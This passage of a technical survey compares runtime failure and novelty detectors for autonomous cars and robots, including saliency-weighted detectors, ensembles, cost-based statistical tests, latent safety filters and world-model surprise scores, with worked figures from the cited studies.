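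*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses attention maps, which is another term for saliency maps. It calculates the derivative of the steering angle with respect to each pixel. Because single maps are erratic, it averages the maps from 20 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Stocco and colleagues tried three ways of turning a map into a score: its average intensity, the average change since the previous map, and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it.

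All three average over the whole map, so they can again dilute the effect of a small object. An object that covers 0.1% of the map changes the average intensity by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, however strongly the steering depends on it.

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares both detectors with ensembles. An ensemble is several driving networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights, and its score is the variance of their steering angles. The test contained 265 failures in which the car left the track. Some happened in unfamiliar weather or light, and others in familiar sunny weather because the driving model was faulty, for example after being trained with wrong labels.

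The detectors had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before each failure. The main measure was F3, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of failures that raise an alarm in time:

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 gives recall much more weight than precision. A detector with a precision of 24% and a recall of 88% has an F3 of 69%, but if the two figures were swapped, its F3 would be 26%. The table gives F3 in per cent, averaged over the three warning times.

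| Cause of failure | SelfOracle | ThirdEye | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or light | 92 | 66 | 87 | 100 |
| Moderate weather | 76 | 47 | 89 | 90 |
| Faulty driving model, familiar weather | 57 | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Average | 75 | 66 | 90 | 94 |

SelfOracle did better when the weather was unfamiliar, and ThirdEye did better when the driving model was faulty. A faulty model violates premise A, that the system is safe on inputs like its training data. The camera images stay familiar until the car starts to leave the road, so an autoencoder has little to detect. In one of Stocco and colleagues' examples, a faulty model missed a right-hand bend and drove straight on. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds earlier, while SelfOracle's passed the threshold only once the car was off the track.

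The advantage with faulty models is also the more reliable of the two results, because both studies found it. In the 2022 study (349 failures), ThirdEye's best version beat SelfOracle in every category, with an average F3 of 85 against 57. It scored 96 against 69 for faulty models and 80 against 33 for extreme weather, where the 2024 study ranked the two detectors the other way round. For that study, Grewal and colleagues tried stricter thresholds and set the warning windows using each recording's actual frame rate, whereas the earlier study had used a fixed number of frames. They say the change in frame rate affected the results for both detectors.

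ThirdEye's lower average in 2024 comes from false alarms. It caught 88% of the failures, compared with SelfOracle's 79%, but its precision was 24%, compared with SelfOracle's 60%. Grewal and colleagues reported each detector at the threshold that worked best for it, which allowed an expected false alarm rate in ordinary driving of 5% for ThirdEye and 1% for SelfOracle. F3 also depends on how common failures are in the test. If one window in five came before a failure, a detector that always raised an alarm would have an F3 of 71%.

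It isn't entirely clear which false alarms the precision figures include. Grewal and colleagues write that they counted false alarms on ordinary sunny drives. If so, an alarm in fog that the car handled well wouldn't lower the precision. But elsewhere they say precision refers to anomalous conditions.

The ensembles have a further advantage that makes the comparison less direct. SelfOracle and ThirdEye were tested with driving models from the earlier studies, but the ensembles needed new ones. Grewal and colleagues trained 138 and kept only those that could drive several laps without leaving the track. In the tests with faulty models, the ensemble therefore probably measured how much a group of sound models disagreed about what the camera recorded as the faulty one went wrong, rather than the faulty model's own uncertainty.

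A five-model ensemble was also faster than SelfOracle, taking 2.5 milliseconds per image compared with 12.8, but a fifty-model ensemble was slower, at 17.7. ThirdEye was by far the slowest, because it has to calculate an attention map for every image.

Access to a controller's internals may add less than these results suggest. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined monitors for one network that maps lanes and another that plans the car's path. Simple monitors that used only the vehicle's state and the network's outputs did better than monitors based on internal activity. Adding internal activity to the simple monitors brought no statistically clear improvement. The audit concerned internal activity in general, not attention maps, but it suggests that a saliency-based detector should have to outperform these simple monitors.

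### Inherited blind spots

The main objection to these methods is that weights taken from the controller have the same blind spots as the controller. If the controller's output doesn't depend on part of the image, the derivative there is zero, and so is the weight. An error in that part, however large, adds nothing to the score.

Suppose the mattress in the lane covers 2% of the frame and the reconstruction is off by 0.3 at each of the mattress's pixels. The mattress then adds 0.02 × 0.3², or 0.0018, to the ordinary reconstruction error. If the controller drives on because its output doesn't depend on the mattress, the mattress adds nothing to the weighted error, so weighting has made the detector worse. Spreading 10% of the weight equally over all pixels, much as Geng and colleagues' lower limit does, would restore only 0.00018 of the error.

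A saliency map used as the detector's input has the same weakness, because an object that doesn't affect the controller's output may not appear in the map. Comparing the controller's actions on the image and on its copy doesn't help either, because the copy may leave out the object and show an empty road, but the controller would drive on in both cases.

Weighting should work better when novelty disturbs the controller. In an example from Stocco and colleagues, part of the car's attention map shifted from the road to the background shortly before a failure. A monitor can detect that kind of change without knowing its cause. The worst case is a hazard that changes neither the controller's behaviour nor its attention map.

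Rupprecht and colleagues found a possible case in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine and must surface before its oxygen runs out. They generated frames in which the agent placed a high value on a move the researchers had picked. Whichever move they picked, many of the frames showed the oxygen meter nearly empty, when the only sensible move was to go up. When they watched the agent play, it died mainly from suffocation, not collisions. Its saliency maps put most of the weight on the submarine and nearby enemies.

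A detector with weights from this agent would probably give too little weight to the oxygen meter, but this is an inference, since Rupprecht and colleagues didn't build such a detector or report the meter's weight. Their generated frames did show low meters, so the weighted training hadn't removed the meter from the model. The agent may also have responded to the meter in the wrong way, and a derivative measures only the size of a response. But if an agent has never learned that low oxygen matters, we have no reason to expect its derivatives to be large for the meter.

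*TaskSense* (2026) presents a world model trained to reconstruct only the parts of an observation that its attention mechanism selects. This keeps irrelevant detail out of the code, but a detector based on the model's reconstruction error would have no reconstruction of the other parts to compare with the input.

Mohseni and colleagues argue that a failure predictor can't learn a driving model's weaknesses if the model is highly accurate, so they used a weakly trained model to produce the saliency maps. This gives the predictor more errors to learn from, but the finished model may make different ones.

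### Weights from other sources

One reply is to combine weights from several controllers, for example by giving each pixel the highest weight that any of them assigns. This works if the controllers miss different hazards. Suppose each of five controllers fails to respond to 30% of hazards. If these failures are independent, all five fail together on only 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, of hazards. But if 20% of hazards never appear in their shared training data, and none of the controllers responds to those, all five fail together on at least 20%. Taking the highest weight also gives more influence to irrelevant features that only one controller uses, which could cause more false alarms.

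The ensembles' good results support this reply only indirectly, because ensembles measure disagreement and don't weight pixels. They also have the shared-data problem. If all fifty networks steer straight towards the mattress, the variance in their steering angles is low and the detector raises no alarm. The driving test included weather, lighting and faulty models, but no objects on the road that every network might miss. Controllers trained on different data, or with different sensors, would be more likely to have different blind spots.

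Another reply is to take the weights from a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. A distant obstacle may lower the expected reward before it changes the steering, so weights based on the value could give an earlier warning than weights based on the next action.

However, the value function usually learns from the same experience as the controller. Rupprecht and colleagues trained a simulated driving agent among pedestrians who crossed the road carefully. They then generated scenes in which the agent expected a low reward. These scenes contained cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the agent's car about to hit a person. When they moved the agent to streets where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over. The agent's input labelled every pixel by the kind of object it showed, so the pedestrians were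 clearly marked. But the agent had not learned that hitting one would be bad, and weights from its value function would probably not have reflected that either.

People can also supply the weights. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, trained world models to reconstruct only the parts of the image that people had judged relevant, such as a robot arm and the object it handles. In simulated robot tasks with distracting videos in the background, agents trained with exact masks of those parts did about as well on most of the movement tasks as agents trained without distractions. In the object-handling tasks, automatic masks based on ten labelled examples gave the clearest advantage when the objects were small. These tests measured the robots' performance, not novelty detection, but they suggest that human judgment can correct the low weight that small objects usually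 get.

People choosing what a mask should include can also miss something the controller needs. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, the mask included the animal's body but not the ground. The agent did worse than one trained on complete images without distractions. Kim and colleagues think this is probably because the ground was missing, since it may matter for contact with the feet. Automatic masks sometimes left out part of the body as well, and the world model learned to leave it out too. Ignoring the reconstruction error wherever a second mask disagreed raised the average score on this task from 486 to 619.

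A mask of known objects also can't include an object nobody thought of, such as a mattress. A mask that marks places, such as the lane, avoids this because it includes anything unfamiliar there, whether or not the controller responds to it. The road mask on LostAndFound worked this way and removed most of the false alarms from buildings and sky. But if a cable hung across the lane at windscreen height, the mask would also exclude any part of it that the camera saw against the sky.

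## Weighting by cost, failure or stated hazards

A lane mask and weights taken from the controller's attention both make some parts of an image count more than others, but neither includes an estimate of how likely harm is or how bad it would be. A rule from decision theory uses both quantities, and all the methods in this section approximate that rule in some way.

### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the probability, given the current input, that harm follows if the controller stays in charge. C_miss is the cost of that harm and C_false is the cost of a needless alarm. If an alarm always prevents the harm, the detector should raise one when

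p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the threshold

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss) = 1 / (1 + r)

where r is C_miss divided by C_false. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives the same threshold for medical screening. If missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm, the test should come out positive at a probability of one third, not one half. For a car, a miss might cost 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, and the threshold is then 1/1,001, or just under 0.001.

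Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed hazard costs 1,000. A huge new billboard appears beside the road, and the probability of harm is 0.0001. Silence has an expected cost of 0.1 and an alarm costs about 1, so silence is better. In another frame, a faint line crosses the lane. Such lines are nearly always repaired cracks, but with a probability of 0.01 this one is a hanging cable that the car will hit. Silence now has an expected cost of 10 and an alarm has an expected cost of 0.99, so an alarm is better.

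A novelty detector would probably give the billboard the higher score, so any threshold low enough to flag the faint line also flags the billboard. The table shows the expected costs for 10,000 frames of each kind.

| Frames that raise an alarm | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 101,000 | 101,000 |
| Billboards only | 9,999 | 100,000 | 109,999 |
| Billboards and faint lines | 19,899 | 0 | 19,899 |
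| Faint lines only | 9,900 | 1,000 | 10,900 |

With its threshold between the two scores, the novelty detector raises thousands of false alarms on billboards and still misses every cable, so it is worse than having no detector.

The threshold for p rises if the fallback doesn't always work. If it prevents the harm in a share s of cases, the left side of the rule becomes p × s × C_miss. In the experiment where a robot arm had to pick up a moving box, stopping the arm could prevent 27 of 68 drops, so s was about 0.4. With r at 1,000, the threshold would be 0.0025.

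Penalizing misses more heavily in an ordinary novelty test doesn't have the same effect. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) gives each of the test's two errors its own penalty, and the best score is still the ratio of the novel density to the familiar one. Changing the penalties moves only the threshold, so the billboard still scores higher than the faint line.

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) goes a step further by including the classifier's mistakes. If a share q of inputs is novel, the classifier should decline to answer when

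q × p_novel(x) × (c₂ − c₃) ≥ (1 − q) × p(x) × (c₁ − L(x))

Here c₂ is the cost of answering on a novel input, c₃ the cost of declining on one, and c₁ the cost of declining on a familiar input. L(x) is the expected loss of the classifier's best answer if x is familiar. The rule therefore accounts for errors on familiar inputs, which a pure novelty detector ignores. But c₂ is the same for every novel input, so the rule penalizes missing a mattress in the lane no more than missing carnival decorations. To fix that, engineers need some source of knowledge about which novelties cause harm.

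### Waiting for costs to rise

The most direct way to weight changes is by the harm they cause. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when a robot's costs in a new setting are higher than expected from its training. The detector uses PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that gives limits on how much worse a learned system can do on new cases than on its training cases.

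Before looking at any training environments, the engineers choose a distribution P₀ over possible policies, for example over a network's weights. Training changes this distribution to P. They draw one policy π from P and keep it. The policy has a cost between 0 and 1 in each environment, and C_S(π) is its average over the m training environments. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, its expected cost in environments from the same source satisfies

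C_D(π) ≤ C_S(π) + √R, where R = [D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)] / (2m)

D₂, the Rényi divergence, measures how far training moved the distribution. The bound is looser when the policy depends more on the particular training environments. With 10,000 environments and δ = 0.01, as in the paper's drone experiment, √R is at least 0.033.

The robot then completes n trials in the new setting. Writing C̄ for the bound and C_new for the average cost of the trials, the detector raises an alarm if

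C_new > C̄ + √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

The last term allows for chance variation in a small number of trials. If the expected cost has not risen, the probability of an alarm is at most δ + δ′, however strange the new setting looks. This guarantee assumes the trials are independent draws from one source. A mirror-image test can be used to conclude, with its own limit on errors, that costs have not risen. If neither test supports a conclusion, the result is "unknown".

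Farid and colleagues trained a robot arm to grasp mugs, assigning a cost of 1 to a failed grasp and 0 to a successful one, and obtained a bound of 0.1 on the expected cost. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, their detector raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on the real robot. In another test, they rearranged the obstacles for a simulated drone in a way that hardly affected its costs. Two common detectors based on the controller's confidence flagged 100% and 98.6% of these harmless changes, while the cost-based tests flagged 0.1%.

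The real drone also flew in wind from a fan. Its policy received only depth images, which don't show wind, so no detector limited to those images or to the policy's output could have detected the change directly. The cost-based tests raised an alarm at the fan's highest setting, about 5 metres per second. With narrower gaps between obstacles, neither test had reached the 95% confidence needed for an alarm after ten flights.

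The robot must incur costs before the test can detect a change. With a bound of 0.1 and a false alarm limit of 5% (δ = 0.01 and δ′ = 0.04), two trials are enough if every grasp fails. If the failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the test needs about 161 trials, of which about 32 will be failures. Rare harm is even harder to detect. If a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the faint lines on the road have an average cost of 0.01. That is below the smallest bound obtainable from 10,000 training environments, so the test isn't designed to detect them, however many trials the car completes.

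Trials are less dangerous when the cost includes near misses. The drone's cost rose when it came within a set distance of an obstacle (50 cm in the main simulation), so it could build up evidence without crashing. Farid and colleagues also suggest using predicted costs instead of observed ones, but then someone has to supply the predictions, and the guarantee would depend on how good they are.

### Relationships that matter to the task

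The structure of a task can show in advance which changes are likely to cause failure. To put a cylinder in a bowl, a robot needs the right position of gripper relative to cylinder, and later of cylinder relative to bowl. Objects in the background usually make no difference. Schneider, Welte and Rayyes (2026), in *RAFAIL*, built a detector around such pairs, which they call relationships. Each relationship k has a novelty score s_k and an importance w_k between 0 and 1. The detector raises an alarm if, for any relationship,

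w_k > 0.5 and s_k > θ_k

where θ_k is a threshold calculated from successful demonstrations.

The importance of each relationship comes from a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Before deployment, this model compares pairs of short frame sequences from the demonstrations and judges which sequence is further along in the task and in which one each relationship matters more. Schneider and colleagues trained small networks on these judgments and used the networks' output to teach the robot's policy to predict importance and progress itself, so the large model doesn't have to run during the task. The novelty score takes progress into account because the same position can be normal at one stage and wrong at another. If the task is to set a cup upright, a cup lying on its side is normal at the start but a failure at the end.

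The detector was tested on 178 runs of three real tasks, with the objects moved to unusual places and unrelated things put in the background. The robot failed in 135 runs and succeeded in 43.

| Version of the detector | Failed runs with an alarm | Successful runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Importance decides whether a score counts | 79 (59%) | 5 (12%) |
| Importance multiplies the score | 51 (38%) | 0 (0%) |
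| Importance ignored | 116 (86%) | 30 (70%) |
| Whole scene instead of relationships | 55 (41%) | 23 (53%) |

The best competing detector, which measures how much the policy's possible actions vary, caught 47% of the failures and raised false alarms on 16% of the successful runs. The whole-scene version did worse than random alarms because it flagged successful runs more often than failed ones. This suggests that scoring relationships works much better here than scoring the whole scene.

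The importance threshold can only suppress alarms, so whether it helps depends on the task. In a pouring task, ignoring importance raised the share of failures caught from 81% to 92% with no increase in false alarms. In a task that involved setting a cup upright, ignoring it caused an alarm on every run, successful or not.

The expected-cost rule shows when the main version is useful. Suppose one run in a hundred fails and an alarm always prevents the failure. If a miss is more than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, using the detector is better than never stopping the robot. Above about 210 times, stopping every run would be better still, because the detector misses too many failures. If a failure is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the robot should not be doing this task with this detector. These figures are optimistic, because the test counted an alarm as correct even if it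 came after the failure.

### Predicting harm and uncertainty together

Latent safety filters predict the harm and learn a fallback at the same time. They use a world model that compresses camera images into a code z, the latent state, and predicts how each action will change it. A classifier ℓ, trained on labelled examples, gives a negative value to codes that represent a failure, such as a collapsed tower of blocks. Apart from a discount factor used in training, the filter's value function is

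V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the predicted code after action a. V(z) measures how close the robot will come to failure even if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If a proposed action would take V below a small margin, the filter replaces it with the safest action it knows. It can therefore step in while the harm is still avoidable, as premise D requires.

The predictions become unreliable for actions unlike those in the training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car whose training drives never entered a dangerous area. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted images showed it jumping to a safe place. A filter based on these predictions would let the car continue.

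Their remedy, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure. Several networks predict the next code, and the uncertainty u is their combined spread minus the spread that each of them attributes to random noise. What remains is mostly disagreement due to missing data. The filter replaces ℓ(z) with

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the model predicts a failure or if u exceeds the limit ε. The engineers calculate ε from ordinary runs, so that few ordinary transitions exceed it.

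The uncertainty estimate has to cover the action as well as the predicted state. In a test where the training data contained no failures, UNISafe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 0.94. A version that used only the density of the predicted code reached 0.77. World models tend to produce familiar-looking predictions even from unfamiliar actions, so checking only the predicted code often misses those actions.

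In Seo and colleagues' next test, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They tested each filter from 1,000 starting positions and got these results, in per cent.

| What the filter avoids | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
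| Anything unlike successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 | 14 |
| Known failures and high u | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Known failures and high total spread | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Combining known failures with uncertainty prevented more failures than either alone. The last two rows differ only in whether the uncertainty includes random noise. Including it makes the filter far more cautious. If running out of time carries a penalty of 1, this extra caution is worthwhile only when the penalty for a failure is more than 10. The difference of two percentage points in failures could also be due to chance.

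A filter can't avoid a hazard that its latent state doesn't represent. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate and lift it before the wax overheated. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had both a thermal camera and an ordinary one, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when it had only the ordinary camera.

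An engineer could easily have overlooked this problem, because a simple classifier that used the ordinary camera's codes to judge whether the wax was too hot was right 87% of the time. That was mainly because most of the images were safe, and its balanced accuracy was only 0.63. Kim and colleagues then trained a world model to predict thermal images from ordinary ones. The resulting filter lifted the pan every time without a thermal camera, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it acted at widely varying temperatures and usually too early.

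Missing information can also cause false alarms. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. An ordinary camera can't show which, and the camera-only model gave a low probability of spilling to over half of the movements that did spill rice. The researchers lowered its alarm threshold until it allowed spills in only 14% of trials with a full bottle, the same rate as a model with a touch sensor. But with an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only model then let the robot pour in 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the touch-sensor model.

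*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this trade-off. Some safe actions have the same representation as unsafe ones, so a filter that blocks every unsafe action in the recorded data must also block at least these safe ones, however well its classifier is trained. The remedy is a better representation or another sensor.

### Hazards described in words

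People can also describe a hazard in words and have a vision-language model recognise it. This requires no examples of failure and no list of objects. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such a model as an observer alongside the car's normal controller. The observer would check the road once or twice a second and hand over to a fail-safe system if it recognised a hazard. The paper compares the observer with FCDD, a detector that gives each part of an image an anomaly score.

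FCDD separated damaged roads from undamaged ones with an AUROC of about 1.00. But all the undamaged roads came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and all the damaged ones came from RDD2022, a collection of road damage photographed in other places with other cameras. A detector could get a perfect score by telling the two collections apart, without recognising any damage. Runwal and colleagues call the result a "domain-shift artifact" for this reason. They also found false alarms on lane markings.

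Two tests could show whether FCDD was detecting road damage or differences between cameras. One would use undamaged roads photographed by the RDD2022 cameras as the negative cases. The other would cut the road out of every image and train the detector on the rest. If its AUROC stayed near 1.00, road damage could not be the reason for the high score. FCDD was also trained on 28,788 images of damaged roads, so the original result wouldn't show how well it detects an unknown hazard even if the cameras had matched.

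The observer was Cosmos-Reason1-7B, a vision-language model from Nvidia. On still images from the same two collections, it flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the undamaged ones. Its precision was 83%, only slightly better than that of a detector that always raised an alarm. Such a detector would have had a precision of 79%, because 79% of the test images showed damage.

On video clips from British driving tests, the observer caught 77% of the hazards but also flagged 47% of the normal clips. An alarm therefore raised the odds of a hazard by a factor of only about 1.7. Runwal and colleagues set a target of 90% recall and say that the observer must not be the only safety layer until it reaches that target.

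Its performance also depended on details unrelated to the road. Storing the model's weights in a certain four-bit format worked well for still images but reduced recall on video to 11%. With that format, a shortened prompt cut recall on still images from 47% to 6%. With the shortest prompt, the program couldn't read any of the answers. Engineers would have to repeat the hazard tests after every such change.

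The best models of late 2026 are much stronger than Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which is small, but perception is still their main weakness on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 leading and smaller models on 544 questions that people find simple, over half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Of all the wrong answers, 73% were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. An AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classification gave 72%.

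More reasoning did little to correct these errors. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its consistency score by 42 percentage points in mathematics and symbol tasks, but by only 3 in vision. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16% of the failures. Even a model that correctly classifies a cable across the lane as dangerous may fail to detect one.

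Asking several models may not help much either if they fail on the same images. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, every model failed on the same 62% of the counting questions and the same 37% of those about recognising text. Neither benchmark measures driving hazards, so the error rates don't carry over to driving, but both suggest that describing a hazard to a model helps only to the extent that the model can recognise it in an image.

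### Hazards nobody foresaw

The main objection to weighting is that a hazard nobody thought of gets no weight. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that engineers generally can't identify everything in a robot's environment that affects the reliability of its learned parts. For example, a delivery drone will meet obstacles that its designers did not anticipate.

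Most of these methods can miss hazards that their designers didn't anticipate. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their detector may miss failures involving objects outside its list, or contact forces that don't show in the geometry. Similarly, a prompt about potholes and cracks directs an observer to those hazards rather than others. Training on examples of hazards has the same limit. According to *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), a classifier trained to separate familiar inputs from chosen outliers is optimal if future outliers come from the same source. For other outliers, its performance depends on how well the engineers chose the training examples.

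Cost-based tests are a partial exception. Farid and colleagues didn't have to specify wind as a hazard for their detector, but the cost function has to include the harm in question. If a drone's cost function measures only distance from obstacles, dropping parcels on people wouldn't raise the cost.

Under the expected-cost rule, leaving a hazard off the list means setting its probability to zero, which is a strong assumption when the alarm threshold is 0.001. If strange-looking frames lead to harm from unlisted causes in two of every thousand cases, an alarm is justified even when every listed hazard is absent. A general novelty score can supply this missing part of the estimate, although it only roughly indicates which frames are strange.

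Suppose a list of known hazards covers 80% of all hazards, and a detector for listed hazards catches 90% of those and none of the others. It catches 72% of all hazards. Adding a general novelty detector that independently catches 20% of hazards of either sort raises the total to 77.6%, but also causes false alarms on an extra 1% of harmless frames, including novel ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the novelty detector is worth adding when more than about one frame in 5,600 contains a hazard.

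The general alarm can also trigger a milder response. If slowing down slightly is a tenth as bad as stopping and would still prevent the harm, the threshold for slowing down falls to about 0.0001. Slowing down may then be worthwhile on frames that don't justify an emergency stop.

Two experiments support keeping both kinds of score. In the first, the block-pulling test, the filter that avoided both known failures and uncertain predictions failed less often than the filters that avoided only known failures or only unfamiliar situations. The filter that learned only from successful runs had less training data, which may explain part of its disadvantage.

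The other experiment is about obstacles on the road. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, start with a general anomaly map from a network that labels the parts of a street scene. They then outline the road and look for gaps inside the outline that the network didn't recognise as road. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, compares each gap with descriptions of 19 familiar classes, such as cars and people. They dismiss gaps that confidently match a class and give the others a very high anomaly score. The rest of the frame keeps its scores from the general map.

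On 100 images with small obstacles, average precision rose from 17% with the general map alone to 67% with the road outline and CLIP. It rose to 75% when Yan and Elger added broad descriptions such as "something unusual in a driving scene", which name no particular hazard. On a set of more varied and conspicuous objects, where the general map already reached 94%, the additions lowered the result to 93%. The method can also filter out a real hazard that belongs to a familiar class. An overturned car, for example, might match the description of a car well enough to be filtered out.

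A general score brings back the weaknesses of novelty detection, so it helps mainly with unforeseen hazards that are also conspicuous. Neither detector is likely to catch a faint cable if nobody has put cables on the list. Engineers can extend the list once they learn of a new hazard, for example by reviewing general alarms after each drive. *AnySafe* (2025), a latent safety filter, accepts new hazards while the robot is running, without being retrained. The user specifies the hazard, and the filter avoids states whose codes are similar enough to the hazard's.

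## What this means for monitoring learned agents

Each action an agent takes changes what it observes next. Suppose a robot grips a cup slightly off-centre. The next camera image shows a slightly tilted cup, which the robot rarely saw in training, so its correction is a little worse and the cup tilts further. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) criticises ordinary out-of-distribution scores for judging single inputs, when failures like this one build up from many related errors. If each step takes the robot 0.2 standard deviations further from its usual path and the alarm sounds only above three standard deviations, the alarm comes at step 16, but the cup may have fallen at step 10.

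Other failures never look new. A robot that stalls in front of a drawer keeps receiving the same familiar image, so its novelty score can stay low for as long as it is stalled.

Repeated checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten independent checks and 64% over twenty. Correlation between the checks changes these figures, so engineers have to measure the false alarm rate on whole tasks.

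### Surprise as an alarm

An agent with a world model already predicts its next observations, so the gap between prediction and observation can serve as a novelty score. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, kept the world model running after training. At each step it predicted the next 16 observations. Once those steps had passed, the program calculated

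e = (1/16) × (|x̂₁ − x₁| + … + |x̂₁₆ − x₁₆|)

where x̂ᵢ is the observation predicted for i steps ahead and xᵢ is the real one. Domberg and Schildbach assume that a large error marks a situation the policy doesn't know either, because the policy and the world model learned from the same data.

They demonstrated the method on individual runs. When they increased gravity by 50%, a simulated walking figure dropped to its knees and kept falling as it tried to get up. The error rose with each fall, so this run doesn't show that an alarm would have come before a fall. They also used a broomstick to hit a real 600-gram quadcopter in flight. The error jumped, then returned to its earlier level after the quadcopter rebalanced itself. An alarm would have been correct about the novelty, but the controller handled the blow.

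Choosing a threshold can be hard. In a third run, a simulated robot arm picked up a ball and held it at a target. During the normal pick-up, the smoothed error peaked at about 1.5, then settled at about 0.4. When Domberg and Schildbach tripled the gear ratio of the elbow joint to imitate a defect, the arm began to swing violently, but the error rose only to about 1.0. A fixed threshold high enough to ignore the pick-up would have missed the defect, so the threshold would have to depend on the stage of the task.

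Averaging over 16 steps also delays an alarm. If a sudden change makes the predictions wrong by the same amount at every later step, only k of the 16 terms in the average reflect the change after k steps, so an alarm set at half the full rise would come after eight steps. For the robot arm that dropped its box, the warning had to come 10 to 20 steps ahead.

### A bound instead of a threshold

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, avoid choosing a threshold by comparing the world model's predictions with one another. Their main world model, DreamerV2, keeps a summary h of what has happened so far. From h and the current image x, it calculates a probability distribution over codes z for the current situation. It can also calculate one without the image, or with an empty history h₀. In normal operation, these distributions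 should satisfy

KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] ≤ KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)]

The left side is the surprise, meaning how far the new image moves the distribution from what the history predicted. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on having neither image nor history. The detector raises an alarm when the left side is larger.

For an ordinary frame, the surprise might be 2 bits and the right side 30 − 8 = 22, so there is no alarm. After a change in the environment, the surprise might be 25 bits and the right side 30 − 12 = 18, so there is an alarm. If the image alone makes the model's estimate worse than having nothing, the right side is negative, and an alarm is certain because the surprise is a KL divergence, which can't be below zero.

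Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the bound on many altered games and simulated robot tasks, with 300 episodes of each. In unaltered environments, its false alarm rate was at most 1%. RIQN, an earlier detector that uses an ensemble of predictors, had rates of 17% to 43% in the Atari games. These rates exclude alarms on harmless changes.

The next table gives some of the bound's results. The AUROC uses surprise alone as the score, and the delay runs from when the change is first observable to the alarm. Zollicoffer and colleagues did not measure danger, so the second column is inferred from each game's rules.

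| Change | Probable effect on danger | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest: unlimited oxygen | Less | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| Seaquest: enemies disabled | Less | 0.962 | 0.2 |
| Freeway: cars change colour | None | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| Freeway: cars become invisible | More | At least 0.99 | At most 0.01 |
| MiniGrid: lava appears | More | 0.732 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot: less joint damping | Unknown | 0.512 | 90 |
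| Four-legged robot: more joint damping | Unknown | 0.507 | 113 |

Unlimited oxygen removes one of the main ways to die in Seaquest, and it was among the easiest changes to detect. In Freeway, the results for recoloured and invisible cars were the same to the precision reported, so an operator couldn't have told from the alarm which change had happened. Lava had the lowest AUROC of the five changes tested in its MiniGrid environment, but the alarm still came quickly, which suggests the full comparison worked better there than surprise alone.

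The changes in joint damping were practically undetectable as measured by AUROC, and RIQN did no better on them. On a cart that balances a pole, RIQN raised alarms within 7 steps of every change, while the bound took 20 to 52 steps for five of the six. But RIQN's false alarm rate there was as high as 68%.

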